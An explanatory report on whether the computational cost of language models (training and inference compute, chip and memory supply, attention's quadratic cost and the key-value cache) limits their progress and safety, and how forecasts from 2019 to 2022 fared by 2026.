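# Safety arguments that rest on the computational inefficiency of language models, and how they aged

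## What does it mean to say that inefficiency keeps a language model safe?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write prose and produce code. Building and running one takes a great deal of calculation, memory and electricity. Since about 2019, some researchers and commentators have inferred from this that language models would remain limited for years, because the best ones would be too expensive to build or run, or because only a few rich companies could afford to own them. Most of them predicted slower progress or a smaller effect on the world, and few wrote that the models would be harmless. Other people concluded from these predictions that the models would be safe. The inference still matters in practice because some laws and company policies impose duties on a developer only when the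 calculation used to build a model exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold.

### What a model uses when it works

Suppose a model reads a 30,000-word report and writes a 750-word page about it. Language models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so this one reads 40,000 tokens and writes 1,000. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learned from data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Engineers measure compute, the amount of calculation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

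Training a model from data costs money once, but running the finished model, which is called inference, costs money again for every page it writes. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that a developer can spread the cost of training over more users, but each new user adds to the cost of inference. According to Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, developers can therefore raise inference spending only so far before the model costs too much to be useful.

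Memory is a separate resource. Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention, a step in which the model compares each token with earlier tokens to decide what is relevant. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the text's length. To avoid repeating this work for the whole report at every new word, the model keeps its results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. *FengHuang* (2025), which presents a design for AI memory systems, explains that the parameters and the cache are what fill a chip's memory during inference. The cache can be comparable in size to the model, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Each model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, about a twentieth of the report in the example.

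The speed of memory matters as much as its capacity. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and its arithmetic units wait. Gholami, Yao and colleagues found in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of servers grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years, while the speed of their main memory grew by a factor of 1.6.

Developers can shrink these needs. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 88 gigabytes at 4 bits. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

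### From a scarce resource to a conclusion about safety

The argument runs through the same steps whichever resource it concerns:

1. A dangerous capability, such as automating cyberattacks, requires at least a certain amount of the resource.
2. The actors in question can afford only a fraction of that amount.
3. The gap closes slowly.
4. Those actors will therefore lack the capability for years, and any harm that depends on it will not happen before then.

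The gap in the second step is the compute margin, which is the resources a dangerous capability requires divided by the resources an actor can afford. If a group can pay for a thousandth of the necessary training, its margin is 1,000.

People have drawn three different conclusions from such margins. One is that progress will stall, because each improvement requires so much more training compute that nobody will pay for it. A cost projection in *Scaling AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, resembles this argument. It estimated that a billion-dollar version of the model it examined would pass only about 80% of a test, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. But users had already exceeded both figures by applying existing models more inventively. CSET did not infer safety from the projection, and warned that a small gain in performance might unlock a risky capability.

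Another conclusion is that capable models will arrive but have limited impact because they cost too much to run. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, exemplifies this view. At the time, writing 750 words with GPT-3 cost 6 cents. With a thousand times more parameters, the same page would cost $60, comparable to the fee of a good human writer. The post also argued that, to transform the economy, copies of a human-level model would probably need to outnumber the human population of about 8 billion, and that the supercomputers to run them did not exist. But it allowed that a human-level model might have drastic effects, and a later note clarified that the post meant inference cost "may turn out to be a bottleneck".

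The conclusion closest to safety policy is that cost will confine misuse to a few actors. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyses how far this holds, using two ideas adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020). Under the access effect, rising efficiency lets more actors reach a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, each actor can also achieve higher performance on the same budget. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's scenario, a large investor reaches a dangerous capability first, followed by a medium-sized company and then an individual. Cost therefore delays smaller actors and gives others time to prepare, but does not exclude anyone permanently.

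A barrier to training stops only those who have to train a model themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that others can pay to use a model over the internet, download parameters that a developer has published, or steal them. Someone who has the parameters needs only enough compute and memory for inference. AI Impacts, a research group, has commented that a single training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the parameters running many copies. Some writers have called this gap between training and inference compute an overhang, though the word now more often means capability that existing hardware could support but that nobody has yet built.

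### How long a margin lasts

Let M be the margin today and g the factor by which it shrinks each year. After t years the margin is M / gᵗ. It has gone when this equals 1, so when gᵗ = M, which gives

t = ln M / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a margin of 1,000, for which ln M is 6.9. If it halves every year (g = 2), it lasts about ten years. If it falls tenfold every year (g = 10), it lasts three.

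Because the date depends on the logarithm of M, overestimating M tenfold moves it by only 3.3 years at g = 2 and one year at g = 10. Large errors in M are easy to make. In the replies to the 2021 post, one reader estimated that GPT-3 used about 500 billion operations per word, and another noted that hardware performing 100 trillion operations a second rented for well under a dollar an hour. On those figures, the 750-word page would take under four seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent, roughly a sixtieth of OpenAI's price. Hardware seldom reaches its full speed, so the real gap was smaller. A margin calculated from the price could thus have been up to sixty times too large, which would move the date by up to six years at g = 2 and less than two at g = 10.

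Mistakes about g are more serious, and the commonest is to leave part of it out. It is a product:

g = h × a × b

Here h is the yearly gain in computing power per dollar, a is algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets the same performance be reached with less compute, and b is the yearly growth of the actor's budget. Researchers often combine compute and algorithmic progress into effective compute, which is the amount of compute adjusted upward for better methods since a chosen date. If methods have become ten times more efficient since 2024, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP today counts as 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 terms.

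An older example from Pilz and colleagues shows the effect of leaving out algorithmic progress. Training a program to classify images in the standard ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of 200 in four years. Hardware price-performance was doubling about every two years, which accounts for a factor of 4. At that rate, hardware alone would have taken 15 years to produce the same fall. Better algorithms halved the necessary compute every nine months, a factor of 40 over the four years. Together, the two account for a factor of 160, most of the observed 200.

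For language models the hardware factor is about the same. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts it at 1.49 a year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.36 to 1.66. At that rate alone, a margin of 1,000 lasts 17 years. Adding algorithmic progress by a factor of 3 a year shortens this to 4.6 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that spending on frontier training runs has also grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and for a company that keeps pace, the margin lasts two and a half years. For a hobbyist whose budget stays flat (b = 1), it still lasts 4.6 years. How long a margin lasts therefore depends on who is trying to close it, and a statement that a capability is "ten years away" means little unless it specifies the actor.

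The value of a is the least certain of the three. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied inference and found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year. When they looked only at models anyone can download, whose prices competition keeps close to cost, and divided out cheaper hardware, a factor of about 3 a year remained. Estimates for training range more widely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a factor of 1.6 a year with data and model size held fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, they found a gain of 12.0 times from better data and 3.7 times from better models, which together make 1.88 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic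 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages. Epoch AI's best guess, from February 2026, is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | How long a margin of 1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 | 8.0 years |
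| Patel and Han | 1.88 | 6.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | 4.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2.6 years |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 2.2 to 1.5 years |

The durations assume that hardware improves by a factor of 1.49 a year and that the budget stays the same. The rows measure somewhat different things, and the high values are based on little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It found a median gain of a factor of 10 a year, with individual cases ranging from 2 to 400, and called the method quite unreliable. Still, the duration in every row is well below the 17 years suggested by hardware gains alone.

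The three factors also influence one another. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the gains from many new methods depend on the scale of training. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in runs thirty times that size. The researchers could only extrapolate to far larger runs, but if the pattern holds there, a halt in budget growth would also slow algorithmic progress, and people who train small models gain less from new methods than the headline rates of progress suggest.

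The factor g does not have to exceed 1 either. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that the price per gigabyte of the fast memory stacked next to AI chips rose by a factor of 1.35 between 2023 and 2025. A shortage of ordinary memory chips followed. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, revenue from these chips in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments grew only about 4%, so the average price was about four and a half times as high. In such a year, an actor with a flat budget ends up further from the goal even if better methods cut the memory needed to a third.

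The last problem is that the formula treats g as constant. Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as a new generation of chips took over. The pace changed more sharply for OpenAI's models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports how well its models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the more likely explanation is a one-off catch-up, in which OpenAI had failed to enlarge its training runs for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The results combine the effects of larger runs and better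 methods, so they can't be used to calculate g. But even if gw is right, anyone who had measured the pace in 2025 and projected it forward would have set the date too late.

### How to judge a claim of this kind

How well a claim has aged depends on what its author predicted, by when, whether the physical limit behind it was real, and whether the conclusion about safety followed from that limit. A claim can hold up in some of these respects and fail in others. The 2021 post on inference cost described a real shortage, since the machines to run billions of copies of a very large model had not yet been built. It set no date, although its author wrote in the replies that hardware looked like a bottleneck if human-level models came within ten years, and perhaps not if they came later. It drew no conclusion about safety, so citing it as a failed promise of harmlessness misreads it.

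Even a correct forecast of the resources a language model needs may not show that it is safe, because a dangerous capability may not require the scarce resource. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and they think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. Conversely, models can become efficient enough to remove the safety margin without harm following, for instance when defenders have had a stronger model for a year and have already repaired the weaknesses that an attacker's model would find.

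## Did the cost of chips and training stop progress?

In the early 2020s, researchers who extrapolated the cost of training made the most detailed forecasts of a limit. They argued that developers would soon be unable to buy progress with ever more compute, though not that AI would stay safe. Their figures and dates were precise enough to check.

### The price of a lower error rate

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) used 1,058 research papers to estimate how fast compute had to grow for the error rate to fall on each of five benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare programs. The benchmarks test naming the object in a photograph (ImageNet), finding every object in a photograph and drawing a box around it (MS COCO), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD 1.1), picking out names in a text (CoNLL 2003) and translating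 from English into French (WMT 2014).

In theory, training compute has to grow at least as the fourth power of performance. Deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, works best when a model has more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the number of examples, n. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, and therefore to n². Error falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples and 16 times the compute.

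In practice the growth was much steeper. On ImageNet, compute had risen as roughly the ninth power of performance, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error took about 500 times the compute. Few papers on the other benchmarks reported the calculation itself. For these, Thompson and colleagues multiplied the number of processors by their speed and running time. That cruder measure gave an exponent of 7.7 for question answering, about 14 for ImageNet and around 50 for the remaining three. From the curves they projected the cost of two targets on each benchmark:

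| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | First target | Projected cost | Second target | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | $10¹¹ | 1% | $10²⁰ |
| MS COCO | 46.7% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | 10% | $10³⁶ |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4.6% | 2% | $10⁷ | 1% | $10¹⁰ |
| CoNLL 2003 | 6.5% | 2% | $10³⁵ | 1% | $10⁵³ |
| WMT 2014 | 54.4% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | 10% | $10³⁵ |

These costs come from the more optimistic of two curves. On the other, which fitted the data about equally well, reaching 5% error on ImageNet would cost $10¹⁹.

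Even the optimistic figure of a hundred billion dollars for ImageNet depends heavily on the exponent. Reducing the error from 11.5% to 5% means dividing it by 2.3. With an exponent of 14, this takes about 116,000 times the compute. The best model of 2020 cost around a million dollars to train, so the total is roughly the hundred billion dollars in the table. With an exponent of 9, it takes 1,800 times the compute, and the cost drops to about $2 billion.

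Programs have come close to the first ImageNet target but have not reached it. *OmniVec* (2023) reported 92.4% accuracy. *OmniVec2* (2025) reported 93.6%, an error of 6.4%, which is apparently the best result so far.

Some of the remaining errors may not be real mistakes, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, although many photographs show several things. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a check of 20,000 of the 50,000 test images in which roughly 20% had more than one valid label. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), human raters reviewed answers that the official labels count as mistakes and accepted a significant fraction of them as correct. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a related study in which nearly half of the apparent errors were valid alternatives, though human reviewers could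 still readily identify about 40% of the best models' errors. If half of OmniVec2's errors were also valid answers, its real error rate would be near 3% and it would have passed the target, but that proportion is a guess based on older models.

The labels may be even worse. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) mentions one project's estimate that about 20% of the test images are mislabelled. Taken literally, this means that a program that named every picture correctly would disagree with about a fifth of the labels, and that a program could score 93.6% only by repeating some of the labellers' mistakes.

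MS COCO is more informative. Its first target corresponds to an average precision of 70, and *DINOv3* (2025) reached 65.6 before an optional step that combines answers for altered copies of each image. That is an error of 34.4%, so again the target was not met. But interpolating between the points in the 2020 table gives a cost of something like a trillion dollars for that error. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of all the largest cloud companies this year at nearly $700 billion. Nobody spent that much on finding objects in photographs. DINOv3's developers took a general vision model with 7 billion parameters, left it unchanged, and trained only the part that locates objects. Reusing one expensive model for many tasks let the field reach this accuracy for less money than Thompson and colleagues had projected.

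The three language benchmarks are poor tests of the forecast. The $10³⁵ cost for recognising names follows from an exponent near 50, which means that researchers had seen almost no improvement from large increases in hardware. We can't learn much about the cost of a better method by extending so flat a trend. The translation "error" is 100 minus a score for overlap with a reference translation. Good human translators choose different words, so no amount of compute would bring this error near zero. A target can also go unmet because nobody is spending much to meet it. Researchers turned to games and then to language once image programs had begun to beat people at some tasks.

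Thompson and colleagues used the projected sums to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend that much. They wrote that deep learning could not reach the targets "along current trends" without a fundamental redesign. They reviewed the available remedies, such as specialised chips, compressing finished models and automated searches for better designs, and judged that none had yet brought large enough gains.

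Their own data suggested a less forbidding outcome. When they added a time trend to the ImageNet analysis, three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or a factor of 2.15 a year, though they doubted that this held for the very best results. At that rate, with M = 100,000 and hardware improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, the margin formula gives about ten years for an actor with a flat budget and less than five for one whose budget grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. A result that would have cost a hundred billion dollars in 2020 could therefore be affordable by 2030.

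A revised version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* extends the analysis to 1,527 papers. A commenter in the Alignment Forum's thread on the paper had objected that the first version ignored existing research on scaling, in which developers train the same kind of model at several sizes and measure the effect directly. The commenter conceded that the revision at least acknowledged this research, but found the response to it unimpressive. The objection matters for the exponents because a survey of published papers mixes the effect of compute with every other difference between the models.

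### A trend that could not continue

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) looked at the size of training runs instead of test scores. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing by a factor of 11.5 a year. Lohn and Musser judged that this pace had roughly held until GPT-3, and asked how long it could continue.

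They first estimated that GPT-3's training cost at least $1.65 million at Google's rental prices, and more probably $4.6 million. A model on the trend line would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2022 it would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), and by May 2023 as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion). In June 2026 its cost would have overtaken US GDP. Even if chips became cheaper, so that a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, this last date would move only to May 2027.

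The supply of chips implied a similar date. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips entered data centres each year, a figure they thought was probably too high. If the trend had continued, a single model finished in December 2025 would have occupied all of these chips for three years. If the supply had been ten times larger than they estimated, the date would have been one year later.

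They thought coordinating processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. The biggest models no longer fitted on one processor. Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion parameters, ran on 4,480 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation. Copies of the model worked on different parts of the data, and each copy was spread over 280 GPUs, which had to keep exchanging results. At a large enough scale, these exchanges take significant time, and some experts doubted that developers could divide the work much further.

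Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break "within two to three years at the latest", and suspected that it already had, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute expected from the trend at the time of its release. They were right. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The old trend would have reached that size in about September 2022, and by July 2025, when Grok 4 was released, the largest run would have been roughly a thousand times bigger.

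The slower pace was still fast. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000 times in all. Part of the apparent slowdown may come from which models are counted. According to Epoch AI, two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used so much compute for simulated games that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that growth slowed when training runs passed about 10²² FLOP and developers had to build large dedicated clusters of chips.

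Lohn and Musser's estimate of the supply of chips has held up well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. If those chips run at 30% of their peak speed, which is typical of large training runs, they provide about a third of the capacity that Lohn and Musser assumed in their deliberately generous estimate.

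Developers have since passed the engineering limit. Their most distant milestone was a model with 100 trillion parameters, which would have needed 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion. That works out at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 4 used. To train Grok 4's predecessor, Grok 3, xAI built a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips, over twenty times as many processors as Megatron-Turing had needed.

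Their forecast was half right. They wrote that progress would slow rather than end, and would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Efficiency did improve, but compute also kept growing massively. They had advised governments to invest in talent more than in outspending rivals because they expected that growth not to continue.

### How much was money and how much was better chips?

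Most of the growth in training compute since 2020 came from larger budgets. Training costs grew by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the observed yearly growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add up, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the increase and better chips for the rest. If budgets had stayed flat, six years of chip improvement at that rate would have multiplied training compute by 11 instead of 10,000.

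Epoch AI has also split the growth into three factors. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips and ran them for 1.53 times as long, and the chips became 1.41 times as fast. Longer training contributed about a third of the growth on the same logarithmic scale, but this source is running out. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, and expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If the other two factors stayed the same, growth would then fall to a factor of 2.4 a year. Developers could make up the difference only by adding chips faster.

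Lohn and Musser compared the trend with spending on public science projects, and thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as the $13 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson. Companies with paying customers turned out to have more to spend than that comparison suggested. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. These totals show that a ceiling based on what governments pay for physics was too low, although they include research and inference as well as training and so do not show that any single model has cost $13 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first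 three months of 2026, and revenue on that scale attracts the investment that pays for the next round of chips.

### What is scarce in 2026

A company that already spends tens of billions cannot simply order more, because at that scale somebody has to build the data centre, the power plant or the chip factory first. Epoch AI estimated, on figures from mid-2025, how the wait grows with the size of the investment:

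| Investment in compute | What has to happen first | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
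| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for it. Longer waits also slow investors' decisions, because investors want to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. On the trend at the time, a company would have owned a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but the lengthening waits pushed the projected date to around 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that determined builders could beat the typical times, as xAI did when it finished its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in 122 days.

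The slowdown has not yet appeared in the largest data centres. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 held the record that September with 100,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 holds it now with the equivalent of 1.5 million. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody opens a larger data centre before then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months.

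The combined computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, an exceptional year, and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock, which includes chips from earlier years, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

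Demand may be growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The answer was 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000, because longer requests make the chips do more calculation and fetch a far larger key-value cache from memory. Estimated demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Supply was therefore at least five times demand for short requests, but demand might already have exceeded supply for long ones, which are common when models work on software as agents.

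A shortage is likely because demand was growing faster than supply. Supply was rising by a factor of 3.4 a year and demand by a factor of about 10, so even a fivefold surplus would last only a year and a half. The demand figure is weak because it comes from token counts at Google and across the industry, which do not account for the size of the models, and part of the increase happened because providers lowered their prices or served people with smaller models. Supply has since grown faster than expected. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This would only delay the shortage if demand grew tenfold a year.

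Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the chip bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory placed next to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. More processor factories would not have relieved that shortage. A shortage of ordinary memory chips followed in 2026, and TechRadar reported a steep rise in their price.

Electricity supply also takes years to expand. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's usage. By Epoch AI's count, the largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, enough to supply roughly a million American homes. The largest power plants in the United States have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI expects demand from AI to keep build times to two or three years.

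### A slower frontier or a dearer one?

So far these shortages have mainly raised prices. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and cut its customers' quotas at peak hours. People who can't afford higher prices for the largest models can switch to smaller ones, and they may lose little by doing so because the price of a given level of capability keeps falling.

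The leading companies have kept growing because they started with a modest share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, so the company could expand faster than the world's supply by taking chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A shortage raises costs for a company in this position, but universities and small firms that can't match its bids may have to go without.

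Two companies can't increase their compute faster than the industry for long. If they start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they will hold two-fifths in two and a half years and four-fifths in five. After that, they can grow no faster than the industry builds. Epoch AI calculated that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and considered this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Money is already tight. Epoch AI noted in June that the five largest spenders were on course to invest more in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

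Progress could continue during such a slowdown. If spending stays flat, a company's stock of chips still grows for some years, and each new generation of chips is faster. Researchers also keep finding better methods, although they may do so more slowly with less compute for experiments. Epoch AI explicitly rejects the idea of a "wall" in 2029.

Growth in the largest training runs may also have slowed already without outsiders noticing. Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025, so its fivefold trend rests mostly on older runs. The evidence for continued growth in 2026 is indirect and comes from the companies' spending and the size of their data centres. Both have kept growing three- to fourfold a year, somewhat more slowly than training compute grew in the years before.

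## How much did the quadratic cost of attention matter?

Money and chips limit how much text a model can read at once, as well as how large developers can make it. The computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length, and several writers took this as a reason to expect that language models would struggle with long documents and long projects. But in GPT-3 this quadratic part made up only a few per cent of the total computation, and memory ran short well before attention required a large amount of computation.

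### What attention computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, d. Take the sentence "The lawyer who defended the miners lost her case". To process "her", the model has to connect it with the right earlier word. Attention does this in four steps:

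1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query for "her" represents the kind of earlier word that would be relevant. The key for "lawyer" represents what kind of word it is, and its value holds the information to pass on.
2. The layer multiplies the query for "her" with the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means a good match.
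3. It divides the totals by the square root of the key's length, which keeps them in a workable range, and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. If "lawyer" has a weight of 0.8, most of the outcome comes from "lawyer".

The roles are seldom this clear in a trained model. Each layer also runs the procedure many times in parallel, in units called heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and each head works with vectors of 128 numbers.

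Each token in a text attends to itself and every token before it, so a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons in every head. For the 40,000-token report from the opening example, that is about 800 million comparisons per head. According to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), matching the queries with the keys in one layer takes on the order of n²·d operations, and so does adding up the values.

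"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, compared attention with recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token after another. For a text of n tokens and a model of width d, the work per layer grows as n²·d for attention and n·d² for recurrence. Attention therefore takes less computation when n is smaller than d, which was usually true of the sentences in machine translation. For very long texts, the paper suggested restricting each token's attention to nearby tokens.

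### The arithmetic for GPT-3

Most of a model's parameters take no part in comparing tokens. They transform each token's vector separately, at a cost that does not depend on the length of the text. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, explain that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs 2N FLOP. Attention adds to this. In every layer, comparing a new token's query with n keys takes about 2·d·n FLOP, and the weighted sum takes the same again. With L layers, the total is

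cost of one new token ≈ 2N + 4·L·d·n

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a model with 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Processing each token therefore takes a fixed 350 billion FLOP, plus 4.7 million for every earlier token.

| Earlier tokens | Attention, billion FLOP | Everything else, billion FLOP | Attention's share |
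|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 9.7 | 350 | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 47 | 350 | 12% |
| 74,000 | 350 | 350 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,700 | 350 | 93% |

At the end of GPT-3's full context window, attention accounts for less than 3% of the computation. It would equal the rest only in a text 36 times as long. Even the 3% figure overstates attention's share, because alternate layers of GPT-3 used a form of attention that covers only nearby tokens. OpenAI's researchers left attention out when they calculated the compute for training GPT-3 and similar models, on the grounds that it typically took less than 10% of the total.

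*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives half as much computation for attention, 2·L·d·n. That figure fits the average token in a full window, which has only half the window before it, while the formula above fits the last token. The paper also shows that N is roughly 12·L·d². Substituting this into the formula above gives a ratio of attention to all other computation of n/(6d) for the last token, which depends only on the length of the text and the width of the model.

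Wider models can therefore process longer texts before attention dominates their computation. The smallest version of GPT-3 has 125 million parameters and a width of 768. If every layer used full attention, attention would take 31% of the model's total computation at 2,048 tokens and half at about 4,600. For this reason, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies small models, includes attention in its compute estimates, though earlier work left it out.

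The common rule that doubling the context quadruples the computation was therefore badly wrong for large models of that period. If a model of GPT-3's shape reads 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048, the total computation grows by a factor of 2.03. Going from 2,048 tokens to a million increases it by a factor of about 3,700. Squaring the increase in length gives 240,000, which is too high by a factor of 64.

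### Why memory ran short first

The key-value cache grows only linearly with the length of the text, but each token takes a lot of memory. In each layer, the model stores a key and a value for every token, each made up of d numbers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and d = 12,288, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, the cache takes 2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes, or 4.7 MB, per token. A full window of 2,048 tokens takes 10 GB. A million tokens would take 4.7 TB, enough to fill 59 chips with 80 GB of memory each.

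With a single user, the cache would outgrow GPT-3's parameters (350 GB) at 74,000 tokens, the same length at which attention overtakes the rest of the arithmetic. But providers serve many users at once. A chip can use each parameter it fetches from memory for every request in the batch, but each request needs its own cache because its text is different. The caches for 36 requests of 2,048 tokens take up as much memory as the entire model, even though attention still accounts for less than 3% of the arithmetic.

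The cache's memory use limited real systems. *Scissorhands* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reported that for OPT-175B, which has the same size and shape as GPT-3, the cache for 128 requests of 2,048 tokens took three and a half times as much memory as the parameters. A server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips and 640 GB of memory could hold at most 34 requests of that length. For models with more than 500 billion parameters, Pope and colleagues reported that the cache for 512 requests of 2,048 tokens took 3 TB, three times the size of the model.

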